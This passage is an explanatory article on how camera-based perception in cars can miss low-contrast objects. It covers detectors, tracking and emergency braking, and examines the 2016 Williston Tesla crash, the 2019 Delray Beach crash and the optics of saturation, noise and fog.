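# Why learned vision systems in cars miss low-contrast objects, and what this shows about reliability in deployment

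## How a car turns a camera image into a decision to brake

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went under a white trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Tesla said the white side of the trailer had not stood out against a bright sky. Checking that explanation takes some knowledge of how a car turns a camera image into a decision to brake.

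A car that brakes or steers by itself must keep track of what is around it, which engineers call perception. Cameras supply most of the visual detail. Radar uses radio waves to add distance and speed, and lidar uses laser light to add precise three-dimensional positions. In its report on the Florida crash, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the general layout as sensors, computers that work out instructions, and actuators that carry them out. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need for Object Detection*, a survey that draws on more than seven hundred articles, divide the computing into perception, which finds the objects; localization, which works out where the car is; planning, which picks a path; and control,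 which follows it.

Each stage works only with what the previous stage passes on. If the image contains no trace of a trailer, no later stage can detect the trailer from that image, and the car depends on its other sensors or on the driver.

Carmakers publish little about how their systems work internally, so this section uses a driverless racing car as its example. Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026) describe the car's whole processing chain in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*. They ran the car, which has seven cameras, three lidars and four radars, at a 2025 race event in Abu Dhabi. A racetrack is much simpler than a road, since nearly everything worth detecting is another racing car, but the processing stages are much the same.

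### From light to image

Light from the scene passes through the windshield in most road cars, then through the lens, and falls on the image sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive pixels. During the exposure, which lasts a small fraction of a second, each pixel builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, and a circuit converts the charge into a number. A pixel can hold only so much charge. Once it is full, or saturated, brighter light no longer changes the number.

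An image processor turns the sensor's raw numbers into a picture. In a typical color camera, each pixel sits under a filter of one color, so the processor has to fill in the colors that each pixel did not measure. It also smooths out noise and compresses the range of brightness into the narrower range that the next stage accepts. This compression always discards some information, and the engineers who tune it have to choose which information to lose.

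The system can already lose an object at this point, even when every component works. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the causes of such losses by whether they arise in the camera, the surroundings or the object itself. One of its examples is glare, where sunlight shining into the camera saturates part of the image and makes a vehicle in that part hard to detect.

### How a detector learns, and what it returns

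The finished image goes to the detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it. The network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations governed by millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It learns what a truck looks like from labeled examples rather than hand-written rules. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and give each box a class, such as car or pedestrian. A training program then runs the network on an image, compares its boxes with the hand-drawn ones, and computes a single number for the total error in position, size, class and confidence. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process on more images until the error stops falling on images held back from training.

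Malvezzi and colleagues used a detector called YOLOv4. They started from a version already trained to detect cars, bikes and pedestrians on BDD100K, a public collection of labeled driving images. They then trained it further on online videos of human-driven racing cars and on nearly 600 images from their own test sessions that they had labeled by hand. This small set was enough because the detector had already learned most of what it needed in the first round of training and the new objects all look rather alike. Road driving requires more labeled images, but Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues point out that labeling is slow manual work and that the dangerous cases, such as a pedestrian crossing in low light, are rare in the data that carmakers and researchers collect.

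For each object, the detector returns four numbers that define a box around it (the two coordinates of one corner, the width and the height), a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be treated as a probability only if someone has calibrated it, which means checking whether boxes with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time and correcting the scores if they are not.

The last steps before the output matter more for the white trailer. A YOLO-type detector scores a dense grid of candidate boxes, more than 20,000 per image at a common input size. Almost all of them cover road, sky or buildings, so training pushes almost all scores toward zero. The software then discards every candidate that scores below a set threshold, and where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the highest-scoring one. The remaining boxes are the detections.

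The detector therefore returns an empty list when the road is empty, and also when a trailer is across the road but its best box scored just under the threshold. It has no separate output for a clear road or for an image too bright to interpret. Williams shows two photographs, one taken in haze and one in snow, in which YOLOv8, a later detector of the same family, missed vehicles, possibly because of the weather. A car that relied on those results alone could turn left into the path of an oncoming vehicle. Some networks do identify open road explicitly, because they assign a class to every pixel, a task called segmentation. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues report that designers have begun to combine detection and segmentation in one model.

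### Counting what the detector gets right

A detector can miss a real object or raise a false alarm by drawing a box where there is no such object. To count these errors, testers run the detector on labeled images not used in training. They usually count a box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the hand-drawn box enough. Often, they require the area the two boxes share to be at least half of the total area they cover.

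Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are real objects. Suppose the test images contain 100 vehicles, and the detector finds 90 of them and also draws 10 boxes around shadows and signs:

- recall = 90 / 100 = 0.9
- precision = 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.9

The two figures are equal here only because the number of misses happens to equal the number of false alarms. With a higher threshold, the same detector might find 70 vehicles and draw 2 false boxes, for a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.97. Neither figure counts the empty road that the detector correctly leaves unmarked, because there is no sensible way to count the places where it could have drawn a box but didn't.

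Because both figures change with the threshold, researchers compare detectors by average precision, which covers all thresholds. They rank the boxes from most to least confident and note the precision at each correct box. For example, with four real vehicles, a detector might produce five boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. At the three correct boxes, the precision is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The fourth vehicle never gets a box and counts as zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks differ somewhat in how they smooth the calculation. Papers usually report the mean over all classes, called mAP, although a car on the road has to run at one particular threshold.

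### From boxes to a tracked object

A box around an object gives its position in the image but not its distance, which a car needs to time its braking. A camera system can estimate distance from the object's apparent size or its position on the road, but Malvezzi and colleagues get it from lidar and radar. Their software projects the lidar points into the camera image, keeps those that fall inside the box, sorts them by range, and uses the range at which most of them cluster. It does much the same with radar, which also measures how fast the object is moving toward or away from the car. Combining data from several sensors is called sensor fusion. Designers can combine raw measurements, intermediate results inside a network, or, as in the racing car, finished detections. The racing team chose finished detections partly because the remaining sensors can keep working if one fails.

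The software may detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, so it links detections over time. A tracker estimates each object's position and speed, predicts where the object should be when the next measurement arrives, and corrects the estimate using the difference between the prediction and the measurement. It also determines when new detections count as an object. In the racing car, this requires a minimum number of matched detections, for example three to five, so that a stray false alarm does not trigger a maneuver.

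The car keeps getting closer to the object during this wait. In one of the team's track tests, the car approached a stationary vehicle at nearly 60 m/s (about 134 mph) and first detected it at roughly 80 m. The tracker accepted the object 150 milliseconds later, at 68.8 m. The camera network takes an average of 4.5 milliseconds to process images from all seven cameras, so computing the boxes accounts for very little of the delay.

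The tracker used in the same test gives every new object the racing car's own speed as a first guess, because cars on a track normally travel at similar speeds. A stopped car is therefore tracked at first as if it were keeping pace, and its estimated motion indicates no collision until further measurements correct the guess. The correction was quick in this test. The estimated speed had already fallen to 6.6 m/s when the tracker accepted the object, and it was close to zero 200 milliseconds later.

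### The decision to brake

Once the system has a distance and speed, the simplest test for danger is the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. For a stationary object 60 m ahead of a car doing 30 m/s (67 mph), it is two seconds. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 m/s every second, so the car needs 30² / (2 × 8), or about 56 m, to stop. That leaves about 4 m, which the car covers in an eighth of a second. If the tracker took 150 milliseconds to confirm the object before the car braked, the car would hit it, though at only about 3.5 m/s.

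Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts on such calculations when the driver does not. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a rule that makes AEB compulsory, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The rule describes a system that warns the driver of an imminent collision, applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. It mainly targets collisions with a vehicle ahead and with pedestrians. In 2019, nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States, and motor vehicle crashes of all kinds killed 6,272 pedestrians. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year.

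AEB is a last resort, and designers have reason to limit when it activates. A car that brakes hard on a highway for a shadow may be struck from behind, which is why the regulator also proposed tests for braking when nothing is in the way. In 2016, 20 manufacturers pledged to fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. One way to meet the pledge was to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. Many current systems do far better, and since 2024 the institute has tested at higher speeds, with a motorcycle and a semitrailer among the targets. The stricter federal standard is proving harder to meet. In November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation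 Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests.

### Who is the backup

How much a missed object matters depends on whether a driver is also watching the road. The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Autopilot in the Florida car was a Level 2 system, which means it steered and controlled speed together while the driver had to watch the road and step in when needed. If the detector in such a car misses a trailer, the driver is supposed to see it.

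At Level 3, the system does the driving in certain circumstances, and a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, according to the archived NHTSA page *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, the system does all the driving in certain circumstances and "the human need not pay attention". Those circumstances are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds its makers designed it for. A Level 5 system would drive everywhere. In a driverless car, another sensor or the software must compensate when the camera misses something, because no one in the car is responsible for noticing.

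SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that makers may fit crash-avoidance features such as AEB to a car with automation at any level, but that from Level 3 upward, avoiding crashes is part of the driving system's own function. The Florida car had both Autopilot and AEB, so either system, or the driver, might have braked for the trailer.

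The Tesla, a 2015 model, also had an earlier generation of vision software than cars have now, and its emergency braking used camera and radar. YOLOv4, the detector in the racing car, came out in 2020, and Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues already focus mostly on newer designs, including transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image, and models that combine vision with language. Tests of recent detectors can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not what happened inside the Tesla in 2016. The crash is also poor evidence of how often a car built today would miss the same trailer.

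## What the records show about the 2016 white trailer crash

The truck had been heading west on US Highway 27A, a divided four-lane road outside Williston, and was turning left across the two eastbound lanes to reach a side road. The Tesla was heading east at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. According to the NTSB, it hit the right side of the trailer at 4:36 p.m., and the trailer's underside sheared off the car's roof. The car then continued for about 910 feet, through two wire fences and into a utility pole. The driver had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

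An attentive driver would have had time to stop. The road crests 1,132 feet west of the intersection and runs straight downhill from there, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. NHTSA staff took their own measurements at the site with a similar truck and car. *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018) reports that a person at the Tesla driver's eye height could see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet and all of it from 961 feet, and had about seven seconds to act. At the braking rate used in the previous section, a car doing 74 mph stops in about 68 m (225 feet), so a driver who braked a little over two seconds away from the trailer would have stopped short of it.

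These figures measure how long a person could see the truck. An automatic braking system brakes only for objects in the car's path. The truck spent part of those seconds in the median, and its trailer blocked the lane only toward the end.

### What the car recorded

Tesla gave investigators data on 53 variables, covering the 42 hours before the crash. For the last 1 minute 35 seconds, the cruise control registered no vehicle ahead. The NTSB found no entry for the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. It also found no record of a collision warning or emergency braking, although the data indicated that both functions were switched on.

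The car's memory card also held camera images, but they came from an earlier, unrelated event. The investigators therefore had no image of the trailer from the car's camera and could not have measured its contrast with the sky, which Tesla's explanation depends on. The NTSB also needed Tesla's help to extract and decode the car's other data, because no commercial tool could read them.

An empty log has several possible causes. The trailer may have left no usable edge in the image, or the vision software may have failed to pick out an object in a usable image. The camera and radar may also have each registered something that the software then discarded. The published data do not show which of these happened, and the companies involved soon disagreed about which part of the system to blame.

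### What Tesla and Mobileye said

Tesla described the crash in a June 30, 2016 post, "A Tragic Loss", which WRAL TechWire reprinted in full. According to the post, the driver and Autopilot both failed to notice the trailer's white side with a bright sky behind it, and neither braked. Tesla also mentioned the trailer's height, but only to explain why the car went underneath. The sentence about the white side was widely quoted, including in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*, which announced that Senator Thune was asking Tesla's chief executive whether the technology had performed as intended.

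Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied the vision chip, almost at once gave a different explanation, which *Autopilot Never Designed to Avoid Scenario of Fatal Accident* (Crowe, 2016) printed on July 1. Mobileye said that automatic emergency braking (AEB) at the time "is defined as rear-end collision avoidance", and that no current system was meant to act on a vehicle crossing from the side. It said its own products would detect vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018, and that Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, would include this ability in its ratings from 2020. If Mobileye was right, the trailer's color may have made no difference.

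Tesla replied quickly, and Electrek published the reply in *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*. Tesla said that since January 2016, Autopilot had triggered emergency braking for "any interruption of the ground plane in the path of the vehicle" that matched a consistent radar signal. At Williston, according to Tesla, the trailer's "high, white side" combined with a radar signal resembling that of an overhead sign, and the brakes did not activate. Tesla's first post did not mention the radar.

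The reply describes a radar signal that "would have looked" like a sign, which reads more like a reconstruction than a log entry, and the NTSB later found no recorded detection of any object. *Tesla Learning is Oxymoronic*, a much weaker source, suggests that Tesla was unsure whether its radar had picked up the trailer. This flyingpenguin blog post is hostile to the company and reproduces part of a press account without naming the outlet. In that account, Tesla officials offered Senate staff two theories. Either the camera and radar both missed the truck, or the camera missed it and the computer rejected the radar signal as false, possibly as an overpass or a sign.

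Tesla and Mobileye each had reason to prefer their own explanation. Tesla attributed the crash to rare visual circumstances, while Mobileye said its product was not sold to handle that kind of crash.

### When the car was supposed to brake

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016 and closed it the following January. Its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), largely supports Mobileye. The Tesla's EyeQ3 chip classified objects using a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was also poorly suited to the situation, because Tesla had set it up to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the car. A truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed of its own toward or away from the radar, so it resembles a fixed object in that respect.

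The NTSB similarly found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The agency discussed the absence of braking in its report under the heading "Factors Not Affecting the Crash".

The same NTSB report describes another way the car could have braked. With the cruise control on, AEB could also respond to an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. NHTSA describes the requirement more broadly, as agreement between the two sensors before any automatic braking. This was meant to avoid braking for things that only one sensor had picked up, such as a sign that reflects radar. Braking for unclassified objects is presumably the January 2016 feature in Tesla's reply, and the cruise control was on at Williston.

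To brake, the car needed the camera and the radar to register an obstacle at the same place in the lane, but it did not need to recognize the obstacle as a truck. If the trailer blended into the sky, the camera did not register an obstacle, and the car would not have braked even with a perfect radar signal. The car also would not have braked if the camera registered an obstacle but the software classified the radar signal as a sign. Tesla could therefore be right that low contrast kept this backup from working, even though Mobileye was right that the main function was never meant for crossing trucks. The NTSB did not establish whether the camera or the radar part of the requirement failed.

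The part about the sign is at least plausible. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), posted that September, explains that an overhead sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips underneath, often appears on radar as a collision course. GPS does not measure height accurately enough to determine whether the car will pass below. The Tesla at Williston was coming down a slope that leveled off 327 feet beyond the intersection, and the body of the trailer ahead was about three feet off the road. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a reconstruction of the crash, attributes the lack of response to the crossing paths of the vehicles and to the "overall physical characteristics" of the intersection and roadway. The investigation found no performance anomalies in the car's systems.

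Morris (2016), in *Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot ‘Blind Spot’*, suggested another explanation, taken from the car site Jalopnik, that the radar sat in the car's nose, below the trailer's body. Morris pointed to a low-speed collision in Utah, where an unoccupied Model S had pulled forward into the overhanging tail of a trailer. But a radar beam widens with distance, so a trailer outside the beam at a few feet may be well inside it at a few hundred. Morris also treated the radar as the main forward sensor, whereas Tesla described it in September as a supplement to the camera.

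That September post announced that future software would brake on radar alone, "even if the camera doesn't notice the object ahead". The braking would start gently and reach full force as the estimated probability of a collision rose to about 99.99%. According to Fortune (2016), Elon Musk told reporters that the radar would detect "anything metallic or dense". The change suggests that Tesla considered the need for camera confirmation a weakness. It doesn't prove that this weakness determined the outcome at Williston, since engineers often fix several things after a crash without knowing which one mattered.

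### Tests with crossing vehicles

Shortly after the crash, NHTSA took a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 to a test track. It first ran both cars toward a vehicle ahead that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. It did this with a human driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with cruise control and lane centering on together. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these runs. NHTSA then used a realistic artificial vehicle to simulate traffic crossing straight ahead and traffic turning left across the car's path, as the truck did at Williston. Neither car responded effectively in either case.

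The agency also asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers about their products. None said that it had designed AEB to brake for crossing traffic in any model up to 2016. In 2011, the final report of an industry project sponsored by NHTSA found that no system could respond reliably to a crossing vehicle, whatever its settings. Systems usually recognized the vehicle very late or not at all because it was in view so briefly, and tuning them to detect it risked more unnecessary braking.

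This is the best evidence for Mobileye's account, because two carmakers' systems failed in the same way in tests that did not use a white trailer. However, NHTSA's report does not give the artificial vehicle's color or the lighting. The car-sized target also blocked the lane for less time than the 53-foot trailer at Williston. The tests show that the ordinary braking function did not work for crossing vehicles, but they are less informative about the rule for unclassified objects, which might have had more time to work on a long trailer.

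### The light on the road

Tesla's account requires a bright sky behind the trailer, and there probably was one. The weather was clear. Calculated from the date, time and coordinates, the sun was about 45 degrees above the horizon and almost due west, behind the car, so it could not have shone directly into a camera facing east. A witness who was driving west behind the truck, toward the sun, told the NTSB that glare was not a problem.

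This rules out the most familiar camera problem, a low sun shining into the lens, but not poor contrast. The sun was lighting the side of the trailer that faced the Tesla, and a sunlit white wall is usually brighter than a clear sky opposite the sun. That difference should have made the trailer easier to pick out, unless both were bright enough to saturate the camera's pixels and appear as the same white. The witness's remark can't settle whether that happened, because a person can see differences in a bright scene that a camera loses.

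The slope also limits how much of the trailer could have had sky behind it. At the 2.15 percent grade in the NTSB report, a car 700 feet from the intersection is roughly 15 feet above it, higher than the 13.5-foot roof of a typical trailer. From there, the camera looks slightly down on the trailer, and the background is the ground and whatever stands on it. By this rough geometry, the top of the trailer rises above the camera's horizon only in the last 400 feet or so, less than four seconds before impact. The trailer was moving into the lane during those seconds, so the sky could still have mattered. But it would have been behind only the upper part of the trailer, and the wheels and the shadow underneath would have remained as cues.

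Neither the NTSB's report nor NHTSA's closing report mentions the color of the trailer. The investigators found that the system was not built to handle a crossing truck in any light, so they did not need the contrast explanation, though they did not reject it.

### The same crash before sunrise

Almost three years later, a very similar crash happened in very different light in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, published in January 2020, describes how a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing a divided highway. The Tesla's driver also died.

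| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4:36 p.m. | 6:17 a.m. |
| Light | Sun high and behind the car | 27 minutes before sunrise, no street lighting nearby |
| Weather | Clear, dry road | Clear, dry road |
| Car | 2015 Model S at 74 mph | 2018 Model 3 at 69 mph |
| Truck | Turning left across the lanes | Crossing the lanes at about 11 mph to turn left |
| Warning or automatic braking | None | None |
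| Detection of the truck | None on record | Inconsistent by camera, never matched with radar |
| Camera images of the crash | None recovered | About 6 seconds of video before impact |

A bright sky cannot have hidden the trailer at Delray Beach. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the car's collision warning and AEB to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. AEB still required the camera and radar to agree, despite the 2016 announcement about braking on radar alone. According to Tesla, the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck", and no camera detection ever matched the radar data.

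The word "consistently" suggests that the camera system detected the truck some of the time. If so, the car's software had partial evidence of an obstacle and did not act on it. This is a different fault from one in which the object never shows up in the image. It is unknown whether the same thing happened in 2016, because the Williston data contain no comparable detail.

The Delray Beach crash makes the bright sky look less important. Autopilot did not brake for a crossing trailer in sunshine and again before dawn. The simplest explanation for both crashes is that Tesla had not designed the system to brake for the side of a trailer moving across the road. But this explanation rests on only two crashes. Darkness can also make a trailer hard to pick out, even one with reflective tape along its lower edge, as the Delray Beach trailer had. The Model 3 in that crash was also a later car, with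 eight cameras and newer software. Bright light may have hidden one trailer and poor light the other. Separating the effects of light and geometry would require driving a car of that generation toward the same crossing trailer in different light, then repeating the runs with a darker trailer. None of the published investigations includes such a test.

### Why the driver did not brake

Tesla's first statement applied the contrast explanation to the driver as well as the car, but the evidence suggests that low contrast does not explain why the driver failed to brake. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the NTSB found that the car detected hands on the steering wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The longest stretch without detected hands lasted nearly six minutes. The car displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. A small force on the wheel was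 enough to clear a warning, whether or not the driver was looking at the road.

The investigators could not determine what the driver was doing instead. Early press reports, including Crowe's, mentioned a DVD player in the wreckage, but NHTSA reported that neither the police nor its own investigator had found one. There was a laptop and a mount for it beside the driver's seat, but no evidence that the laptop was in use.

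The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use it contrary to Tesla's guidance. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed it on a highway with cross traffic. In the Delray Beach case, the NTSB also named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads as a contributing factor. NHTSA identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or AEB, but noted that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed.

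### Was it white on white?

Tesla claimed that the camera could not see a white trailer against a white sky, and no published image or measurement supports this. The claim is plausible because Tesla had data and engineers that outsiders did not, the sky was probably bright, and a camera that registered nothing would have been enough to prevent braking under the agreement rule. But the car would probably have failed to recognize the side of a trailer as a vehicle whatever the trailer's color, and Tesla partly blamed the radar in its second statement.

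Low contrast may have contributed to the failure of one backup function, where its effect could have been anything from large to none. The track tests and the Delray Beach crash suggest that a dark trailer making the same turn that afternoon would also have been in serious danger of being hit.

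## How contrast is lost between the scene and the image

Tesla's explanation of the Florida crash holds only if the white trailer and the bright sky looked alike in the car's camera image. The two may have been equally bright, or the camera may have recorded both as the same white although one was brighter. Scattered light may also have left too little contrast between them. It takes some arithmetic to tell these cases apart.

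### Luminance and contrast

A camera responds to luminance, the light that a surface sends toward it, which engineers give in candela per square meter (cd/m²). Contrast is the difference in luminance between an object and its background, divided by the luminance of the background:

contrast = (object − background) / background

A trailer at 12,000 cd/m² in front of a sky at 10,000 cd/m² has a contrast of 0.2, which is the difference in luminance (2,000) divided by the luminance of the background (10,000). These figures are illustrative, since nobody measured the real ones at Williston. An object darker than its background has a negative contrast, down to −1 if it is perfectly black. Optical engineers often use Michelson contrast, which divides the difference by the sum of the two luminances. This gives 0.09 for the same trailer, so a contrast figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

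The two luminances can be checked against typical daylight values. DIAL, a lighting-software company, explains that the luminance of a matt surface depends on how much light reaches it and what share it reflects. The formula is reflectance × illuminance / π, with illuminance in lux. Full sun delivers roughly 100,000 lux to a surface facing it directly. With the sun 45 degrees up, as at Williston, a vertical wall on the sunny side gets about 70,000 lux. White paint that reflects 80% of this has a luminance of about 18,000 cd/m², and dirty paint that reflects 60% has about 13,000. A clear sky well away from the sun is typically between 3,000 and 10,000 cd/m², and brightest near the horizon.

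On these figures, the sunlit trailer had a contrast of at least 0.3 with the sky, and probably much more. A trailer can match the sky more easily in shade. When only the sky lights the wall, at perhaps 15,000 lux, the same clean paint has a luminance of only about 4,000 cd/m², well within the range of a blue sky.

### Exposure and saturation

The camera then has to turn luminance into numbers. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a paper on designing cameras for detectors, use a simple equation for this:

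pixel value = light × exposure time × gain

Gain amplifies the signal electronically after the exposure. A pixel's value cannot go above the white level, which is 255 when each pixel is stored in 8 bits. Exposure time and gain together effectively set the luminance at which a pixel saturates.

Suppose the pixels saturate at 16,000 cd/m². A linear 8-bit camera records the trailer as 12,000 / 16,000 × 255, or about 191, and the sky as about 159, so the contrast in the image is still 0.2. If the pixels saturate at 8,000 cd/m² instead, the camera records both surfaces as 255 and the contrast is lost. No later processing of that image can recover it, because the two values are identical.

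| Illustrative case | Trailer | Sky | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene itself, in cd/m² | 12,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| Camera saturates at 16,000 | 191 | 159 | 0.2 |
| Camera saturates at 11,000 | 255 | 232 | 0.1 |
| Camera saturates at 8,000 | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| 10,000 of scattered light added, camera saturates at 32,000 | 175 | 159 | 0.1 |

The loss can be partial. In the row for 11,000, the trailer has saturated but the sky has not, so half of the contrast remains.

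A shorter exposure preserves the trailer's contrast but loses contrast in the dark parts of the image. Consider a pedestrian in deep shade at 120 cd/m² in front of a wall at 100 cd/m², again a contrast of 0.2. With the camera set to saturate at 16,000 cd/m², the pedestrian's pixel value before rounding is 1.9 and the wall's is 1.6. The camera rounds both to 2, so the image shows no difference between them.

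### Noise, dynamic range and brightness levels

Even where two surfaces get different numbers, noise can hide the difference. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly from one exposure to the next. Lin, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications*, note that for this source of noise, the signal-to-noise ratio equals the square root of the number of photons captured. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons from the sky and its neighbor collects 12,000 from the trailer, the difference of 2,000 is about 13 times the typical random variation in that difference. With 10 and 12 photons, the contrast is still 0.2, but the difference is less than half of the random variation. A large object may still be detectable then, because the noise partly averages out over many pixels, but a small or distant object covers too few pixels for that.

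A longer exposure collects more photons, but Lin and colleagues point out that motion blur grows in direct proportion to exposure time, while the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of exposure time. Four times the exposure therefore gives twice the signal-to-noise ratio and four times the blur. Heat also adds noise, which doubles with every 8 °C rise in typical modern cameras. This is a problem for a camera that sits behind a windshield in the sun.

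A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can usefully record in one image. Engineers usually give it in decibels, where every 20 dB is a factor of ten. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) modeled an automotive sensor, also used in a Mobileye product, with a range of 55 dB, or about 560 to 1. Their simulated street scenes typically had a range of about 500 to 1. Such a scene fits within the sensor's range only if the exposure is almost exactly right, and a street that includes a tunnel mouth or the sun exceeds that range.

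Newer sensors can cover 120 dB, or a million to one, but the image processor may have to compress that range into far fewer brightness levels. If it spreads the range over 256 levels on a logarithmic scale, each level is about 5.6% brighter than the one below. The trailer and the sky, which were 32 levels apart on the linear camera that saturates at 16,000, are now only about three levels apart. The edge between them is still in the image, but it is much fainter and so harder to detect. Real processors use more complex curves, many of which adapt to each part of the image.

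### Matching backgrounds, glare and haze

People often describe all low-contrast failures as glare, which mixes up three causes.

An object that truly matches its background has no contrast for the camera to record. A better exposure or a cleaner lens would not help, so the car has to rely on other visual cues or other sensors.

When the sensor saturates, the camera loses a brightness difference that exists in the scene. A shorter exposure or a sensor with more range would have kept it. The sun is the extreme case. DIAL lists the sun's luminance at up to 1.6 billion cd/m², more than 100,000 times that of the sky in the worked example, so no practical exposure suits both.

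Scattering adds light that did not come from the object. If the windshield or the lens scatters an extra 10,000 cd/m² over the whole image, the trailer appears at 22,000 and the sky at 20,000, and the contrast falls from 0.2 to 0.1. This amount is plausible, since a dirty windshield that receives 100,000 lux from a low sun and spreads a tenth of it over a cone about 65 degrees wide would add roughly that much. Software can subtract an even veil of light and stretch the remaining brightness range, but the added photons also add random variation, which the stretching amplifies along with the contrast.

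Fog, haze and dust also scatter light, with an effect that depends on distance. The standard description is Koschmieder's law. Let L₀ be the luminance of the object up close, Lₛ the luminance of the sky at the horizon, d the distance in meters, and β the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly each meter of air weakens the light. The luminance that reaches the camera is

L(d) = L₀ e^(−βd) + Lₛ (1 − e^(−βd))

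The first term is the object's own light, which fades with distance. The second is daylight that the fog scatters into the line of sight, which builds up until the object looks like the horizon. For an object in front of the horizon sky, subtracting Lₛ and dividing by it gives a simpler result:

contrast at distance d = contrast up close × e^(−βd)

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains, which is 3 / β. In fog with a visibility of 200 m, β is 0.015 per meter. At 68 m, the stopping distance calculated earlier for a car at 74 mph, the trailer's contrast drops from 0.2 to about 0.07. The law assumes uniform fog in daylight. At night, much of the scattered light comes from the car's own headlights, so the law no longer applies in this form.

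Engineers can tell these causes apart by how contrast changes with distance. Fog removes less contrast as the car gets closer to an object, while dirt on the windshield removes the same share at every distance, as long as the light stays the same.

Clear weather at Williston largely rules out fog, and the sun's position largely rules out sunlight on a dirty windshield. The estimate above also makes a true match unlikely. Saturation is therefore the most plausible form of Tesla's claim. Testing it would require the camera's exposure settings at the time, which the investigators did not publish.

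Safety engineers draw a further line between a broken camera and a working one in bad conditions. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the problems of cameras, lidar and radar by origin into five classes:

- hardware, such as dead pixels or a cracked lens
- environmental, such as glare, a low sun, raindrops on the lens, or contrast lost in fog
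- calibration, such as a camera that has shifted from its original angle
- software, meaning errors in the sensor's own processing before the detector runs
- synergistic, meaning combinations of the others

They also released software that adds 94 such problems to recorded data, 41 of them for cameras, at four levels of severity. Unlike hardware, calibration and software problems, an environmental problem such as glare is not strictly a fault under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, because nothing has malfunctioned. A camera can therefore pass a check for broken parts while its image is useless. Glare falls under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation.

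A trailer that actually matches the sky does not clearly fit any of the five classes, because the sensor is working properly and nothing is interfering with the light. Williams's scheme fits this case better because it allows for low contrast that comes from the object and its surroundings together.

### Automatic exposure and tunnels

A camera in a moving car has to keep adjusting its exposure. The simplest method adjusts it to keep the average pixel value near mid-gray. Yan and colleagues describe one such rule, which multiplies the exposure by half the white level divided by the average pixel value. This raises the exposure when the image is too dark on average and lowers it when the image is too bright.

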